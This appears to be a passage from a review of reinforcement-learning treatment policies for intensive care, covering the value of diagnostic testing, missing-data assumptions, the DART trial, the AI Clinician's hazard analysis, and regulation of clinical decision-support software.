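When 10% of patients are sick, treating everybody is barely better than treating nobody, and testing gains 1.3 points more than treating everybody. When 2% are sick, it is best to neither test nor treat, because testing everybody loses more points than it gains. Testing is the best choice when between 2.5% and 75% of patients are sick.

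The rows for 5% and 25% match the untested patients at the first and second hospitals. A policy that can only give or withhold the drug needs opposite rules for these two groups, but one that can also order the test recommends the right action at both hospitals, even if nobody knows which percentage applies. This is a large advantage because the percentage often can't be determined from records with MNAR gaps.

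The advantage of testing depends on the test being accurate and carrying a small penalty. With a penalty of 1.5 points, testing would be best only when between 7.5% and 25% of patients are sick, and with a penalty above about 1.8 points it would never be best. If the penalty were 0.5 points but the test missed a fifth of the sick patients and wrongly flagged a tenth of the well ones, testing would gain 0.92 points instead of 1.5 when 10% of patients are sick.

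### Estimating the value of testing from past records

Real patients need a series of decisions about both tests and treatments. A *joint testing-and-treatment strategy* is a rule that covers both, such as measuring lactate every six hours and starting a vasopressor if it exceeds 4 mmol/L. In 2008, the statisticians James Robins, Liliana Orellana and Andrea Rotnitzky published a method for estimating the results of such strategies from past records. Liu, Shahn and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient estimation of optimal regimes under a no direct effect assumption*, build on it. They score each patient by

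utility = health outcome − cost per test × number of tests

The *value of information* is then the average utility of the best strategy with testing minus that of the best strategy without it. In the table, this value is 1.3 points when 10% of patients are sick.

The method assumes that a test has *no direct effect*, meaning that it affects the patient only by changing treatment. An analyst can then estimate the outcomes of less frequent testing by ignoring some of the test results in the record.

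Patients with HIV need to switch drugs when their first combination fails, and a falling count of CD4 immune cells is a sign of failure. The DART trial in Uganda and Zimbabwe measured every patient's CD4 count every 12 weeks, but withheld the results from the doctors of a randomly chosen half of the patients. Liu and colleagues recount that the death rate was 35% higher in that half (95% interval 10% to 65%). Because the patients were divided at random, the difference is evidence that giving doctors the results saved lives.

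Ford, Robins and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Different CD4 Cell-Count Monitoring and Switching Strategies on Mortality*, used the trial's data to compare different testing schedules, which the trial itself did not do. To illustrate their procedure, suppose the strategy is to switch drugs when a test shows a CD4 count below 100. A patient has counts of 210 at the start, 140 at week 12, 90 at week 24, 80 at week 36 and 70 at week 48, and switches drugs at week 52.

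Under the strategy of testing every 12 weeks, this patient should have switched soon after week 24. Ford and colleagues allowed a delay of 12 to 16 weeks, after which they stopped counting the patient towards that strategy. Under the strategy of testing every 48 weeks, they ignored the results in between, so the first low count they used was at week 48 and the patient's treatment fit the strategy. They gave extra weight to patients whose treatment still fit a strategy, to represent similar patients whose treatment no longer did. The weights accounted for every CD4 count, including those the strategy ignored, because doctors might have reacted to those too.

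| CD4 tests after the first 48 weeks of treatment | Estimated survival after another 240 weeks | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 12 weeks | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Every 24 weeks | 96% | 95% to 97% |
| Once, at 48 weeks | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Never | 92% | 91% to 94% |

A single test provided most of the benefit, and testing every 12 weeks appeared no better than every 24. The benefit was concentrated in the 11% of patients whose count was still below 100 after 48 weeks. Among them, the death rate was 2.4 times as high when doctors did not see the results, compared with 1.1 times among the rest. The trial team had estimated that testing every 12 weeks cost at least $3,000 per additional year of healthy life, about twice the $1,440 they considered cost-effective in those countries.

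The no-direct-effect assumption can also greatly reduce the number of patients needed, because a patient who was tested often can provide evidence about several less frequent schedules instead of only the one the doctors followed. Liu and colleagues cite an HIV study in which, under this assumption, one patient provided as much information as 50 would have otherwise. If the assumption is false, however, the estimator used in that study gives wrong answers no matter how many patients there are.

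### Obstacles in intensive care

Dozens of blood samples have a noticeable direct effect on a patient, though one lactate sample probably does not. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, report that around 95% of intensive-care patients have low haemoglobin by their third day. Blood drawn for tests accounts for almost half of the variation in the amount of blood patients are transfused. *Predicting Abnormal Laboratory Blood Test Results in the Intensive Care Unit* adds discomfort and poor sleep to the harms. An analyst can count these harms against ordering a test, but only with a reasonable estimate of their size.

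A narrower version of the assumption, that measuring a quantity does not change it, can also fail. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), which is about policies that choose what to measure, requires this condition. It holds for lactate but fails for haemoglobin if staff test it often enough, because each sample removes some blood. An urgent test may also bring a nurse to the bedside who notices something unrelated, so the analysis would overstate the benefit of the test itself.

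The larger obstacle is that nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown. In DART, every patient had a CD4 count every 12 weeks, so the analysts could ignore some results without having to estimate any missing ones. Intensive-care records lack results for the patients whose doctors saw no need for a test. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives three conditions for estimating the value of a measurement from such records: the gaps must be missing at random (MAR), the measurement must have no direct effect, and the data must include enough examples of each choice of measurement. A hospital could meet the first and third conditions by randomising some lactate tests, but existing databases contain no such experiment.

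### Policies that order blood tests

Intensive-care units probably do many unnecessary tests. *Predicting Abnormal Laboratory Blood Test Results in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a Canadian unit where physicians reviewed 694 blood tests and judged 48.7% of them essential. Cheng and colleagues tried to learn a better testing schedule from the records of 6,060 patients in MIMIC-III. Every hour, their policy decided whether to order each of four tests: lactate, white blood cell count, and two measures of kidney function.

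A statistical model first estimated each patient's measurements hour by hour, with a margin of uncertainty. The policy used these estimates, the last measured results and their age. Its reward had four parts:

- a reward for testing when the estimated SOFA score had just risen by at least 2 points
- a reward if a treatment such as a vasopressor, antibiotics or dialysis began within the next hour
- a reward if the estimated value had moved far from the last measured one
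- a penalty for each test, which shrinks as the previous result gets older

With the team's settings, the penalty for repeating a test after *h* hours is exp(−*h*/6), so the penalty for a repeat lactate is 0.85 after one hour and 0.14 after twelve. The team kept the four parts separate instead of adding them up, and the policy generally orders a test only if ordering it looks at least as good as not ordering it on all four. It also orders any test that it has not recommended for 24 hours.

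Cheng and colleagues report that the policy reduced the frequency of tests and typically ordered them well before a patient needed ventilation or dialysis. However, the number of tests partly reflects the team's choice, because they tuned the cost term until the policy ordered about as many as the doctors had. The findings are also estimates from past records, so they do not show what doctors would have done with earlier test results.

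The rewards don't measure the value of information either. In the example of the perfect test, a result has value only if it changes who receives the drug. But a doctor already convinced that a patient is in shock may order a lactate test and start a vasopressor without waiting for the result. The test then earns the treatment reward even though it didn't influence the treatment. The third reward depends on how far the estimate has moved, not on how uncertain it is, so the policy can earn it by confirming something the model already predicts with confidence.

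*Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost* (Aguiar, Mofid and Nam, 2020) used a simple computer game to study a program that decides when to take measurements as well as how to act. The program has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. It loses 1 point per time step and 8 points whenever it checks the car's position or speed, and otherwise it relies on the last values it measured. It learned much faster when its inputs included the age of those values. Without the ages, it took more than 200 attempts to reach the top in under 10,000 steps. With them, it also checked far more often.

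Replacing old values with a neural network's predictions improved learning further. Aguiar and colleagues see the benefit of including the values' ages as support for informative missingness, but in the game, clinicians' judgement doesn't determine which values are missing. The result shows that knowing a value's age helps, which is a separate reason to include the time since the last measurement in a treatment policy.

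### Checking whether the advice depends on a missing value

A developer can also keep the policy as it is and find out which recommendations depend on guesses about the missing data, for example by repeating the whole analysis under a range of MNAR assumptions and recording where the advice changes. A MAR analysis might put the share of sick patients among the untested at 10%, while experienced doctors consider anything from 4% to 20% plausible. If the only choice is whether to give the drug, the advice changes within that range, at about 9%. If the test is available, the advice is to test at every value in the range. Reporting where the advice changes is more useful to a doctor than reporting a range for the policy's average value.

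A developer who uses bounds to choose the option with the better worst case could increase deaths. For the 1,000 patients with the same apparent lactate, the upper bound on mortality was 83.1% if everyone received the vasopressor and 23.5% if nobody did. Treating nobody has the better worst case, but it would lead to 30 more deaths than the doctors' decisions. Since the records don't show which option is safer, it would be better to give no advice for this group and leave the decision to the doctors, who could see the patients' skin.

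Developers can also alter individual records and watch the recommended dose. Several alterations are informative:

- Hide a lactate result that staff did measure. If the policy's advice changes, the developer can compare it with the advice based on the real value.
- Put a range of plausible values into a gap, such as 1.2, 2.4 and 3.8 mmol/L. If the dose is the same for all of them, the missing result does not matter. If the dose changes, the patient may need a test.
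- Keep the value the same and change only its age, or only the record of a new order. A large change in dose suggests that the policy relies heavily on the doctors' own concern.

Hiding lactate results works only for patients whom doctors chose to test, and it creates patients who look ill but have no result. Such patients may be rare in the original records, so developers should allow for the possibility that a policy reacts strangely to them without being dangerous in practice. Filling in results that are really missing avoids this problem, but nobody knows the right values.

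The simplest safeguard is to withhold advice when a key value is missing or too old, but a strict age limit would leave clinicians without advice for much of the day. Cheng and colleagues found that staff typically measured each of the laboratory tests in their study only two or three times a day. If the policy accepts only lactate results less than four hours old, it gives no advice half of the time when results arrive every eight hours, and two thirds of the time when they arrive every twelve. A better rule would withhold advice only if the value is old and the recommended dose would change across the plausible range of current values.

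Withholding advice also makes a policy easier to evaluate. When the policy leaves a decision to the clinicians, it matches them at that step, so the patient's importance-sampling weight does not change. If a policy and the clinicians agree 95% of the time at each of 18 steps, they agree at every step for about 40% of patients. If the policy gives advice at only six of those steps, they agree throughout for about 74% of patients, so more patients contribute to the estimate.

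Withholding recommendations when a result is missing also has drawbacks. The policy would give the least advice about patients whom staff measure least, including any group that staff undertest. Doctors may also take the lack of a recommendation as reassurance, so the display should state that the policy has no recommendation and which result is missing.

### Four hazards in the AI Clinician's advice

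None of these checks shows that a policy avoids plainly dangerous doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician for this directly. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and several of the AI Clinician's original developers. Two team members explain in the university's blog post *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that the AI Clinician had no built-in rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

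The doctors on the team defined four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, and counted how often each arose across 984,269 points in MIMIC-III records. Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, which gives a rough idea of whether a patient needs fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Times it arose | Clinicians' unsafe share |
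| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial and central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

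The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors for three of the hazards. The difference for the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
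| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, a modest improvement given that the team had designed the penalty to prevent them. A penalty makes unsafe doses less likely but still possible. Because the hazards have exact thresholds, a program could block unsafe doses before displaying any advice.

The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the AI Clinician than it looks. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly. They may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, or kept blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage. Some end-of-life patients probably also remained in the data, which would inflate the doctors' count of unsafe decisions and teach the policy to leave low blood pressure untreated.

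The estimated values deserve little weight. They were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. If the reward was +100 for survival and -100 for death, as in the first version, a value of 0 implies that about half of the clinicians' patients died, but 13.2% died in the MIMIC-III group that Liang and colleagues studied. The value of 99.5 is also higher than the 84 to 88 points that a survivor would earn with the original discounting.

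Missing data were not among the four hazards. Festor and colleagues followed a safety method called AMLAS, which includes checking whether the data are complete, but they omitted that step and referred readers to the original AI Clinician article. Yet each hazard depends on a measurement. Suppose a patient's last charted pressure is 70 and the true pressure has since fallen to 50. If the program carries the 70 forward, a recommendation of no treatment passes the check. Central venous pressure is a bigger problem because measuring it requires a catheter that many patients do not have.

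A fuller list of hazards could therefore include recommendations based on missing or old data, such as stopping a vasopressor when nobody has charted a blood pressure for an hour, or making a large dose change based on the previous day's lactate result. A developer could count these in past records, as Festor and colleagues did for the other hazards.

### Silent running and trials on patients

Festor and colleagues next put doctors and the AI Clinician together in a simulated intensive-care unit to study when the doctors trusted its advice. Simulation can reveal confusing displays and misplaced trust without endangering anyone. But the simulated patients' records have only the gaps that the researchers put there, so simulation reveals little about how well the policy works with a real unit's records.

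A hospital can test a policy silently by connecting it to live records without showing its advice to doctors. The developers can then check whether lactate results arrive as quickly as they did in the training data, whether the drug tables are filled in during the shift or only afterwards, and how often the policy has to use an old value. These problems are easy to miss in a research database, where every result that eventually arrived is already in place.

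Silent running can't establish that the advice is good. Doctors still treat patients as they normally would, so developers must still estimate what would have happened under the policy, with all the difficulties of off-policy evaluation. Silent running also can't show whether doctors would order fewer tests once they could see the advice. Answering either question requires a trial in which staff use the tool.

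Few such trials exist. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed included one. The first system adjusted insulin for type 2 diabetes, the second controlled an electrical brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, and the third guided treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. None was for intensive care. Even a prominent study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used only past records from several databases.

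The diabetes trial published in 2023 was a proof of concept with 16 hospital patients. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low glucose. The result is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital under close attention. The data were also much more regular than intensive-care records. Frost and colleagues note that the diabetes system worked with seven periods a day and that the brain-stimulator data were already evenly spaced. Success in these settings is therefore weak evidence that a sepsis policy could cope with gaps that depend on a doctor's judgement.

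A trial of a sepsis policy would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16% to 14%. Researchers should also record how often staff test patients in both groups. If the policy's group has more lactate tests and fewer deaths, the benefit may have come from the extra tests rather than the recommended doses. If it has fewer tests, later versions of the policy will learn from records in which a missing result means something different from what it meant in the original data.

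*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. By that standard, a tool that suggests a lactate test needs less evidence than one that suggests a vasopressor dose, and a system that controls the infusion pump needs the most. Suggesting tests is a sensible place to start, since the doctor still interprets the result. It would also provide measurements that past records cannot, from patients whom doctors would otherwise have left untested.

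### Reporting standards and regulation

Official standards deal with missing data mainly by requiring developers to disclose it. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about prediction models, calls for researchers to report how much data was missing, how they handled it, and how users of the model should deal with missing or poor-quality inputs. The last item is the most useful for patients because it concerns the model's use at the bedside. But the checklist covers prediction models, not treatment policies, and a team can satisfy it by stating that they carried old values forward, even if that was a poor choice.

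The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on decision-support software explains which tools are exempt from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. To support this, the guidance recommends that the software point out relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected input values. Under the guidance, tools for time-critical decisions are not exempt, so a vasopressor policy for septic shock probably would not be either.

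The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires the data used to train and test these systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying. As of late 2026, these requirements had not yet taken effect for medical devices.

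The requirement for complete data is hard to apply to intensive care. If an analyst fills every gap and discards the indicators of which values were missing, the table looks complete but no longer shows what the staff knew. For a treatment policy, it is more sensible to read the requirement as meaning that the data should include whatever doctors used to choose a treatment and when they measured it. None of the three documents sets out a test of whether a policy's advice would change under different assumptions about the missing values.
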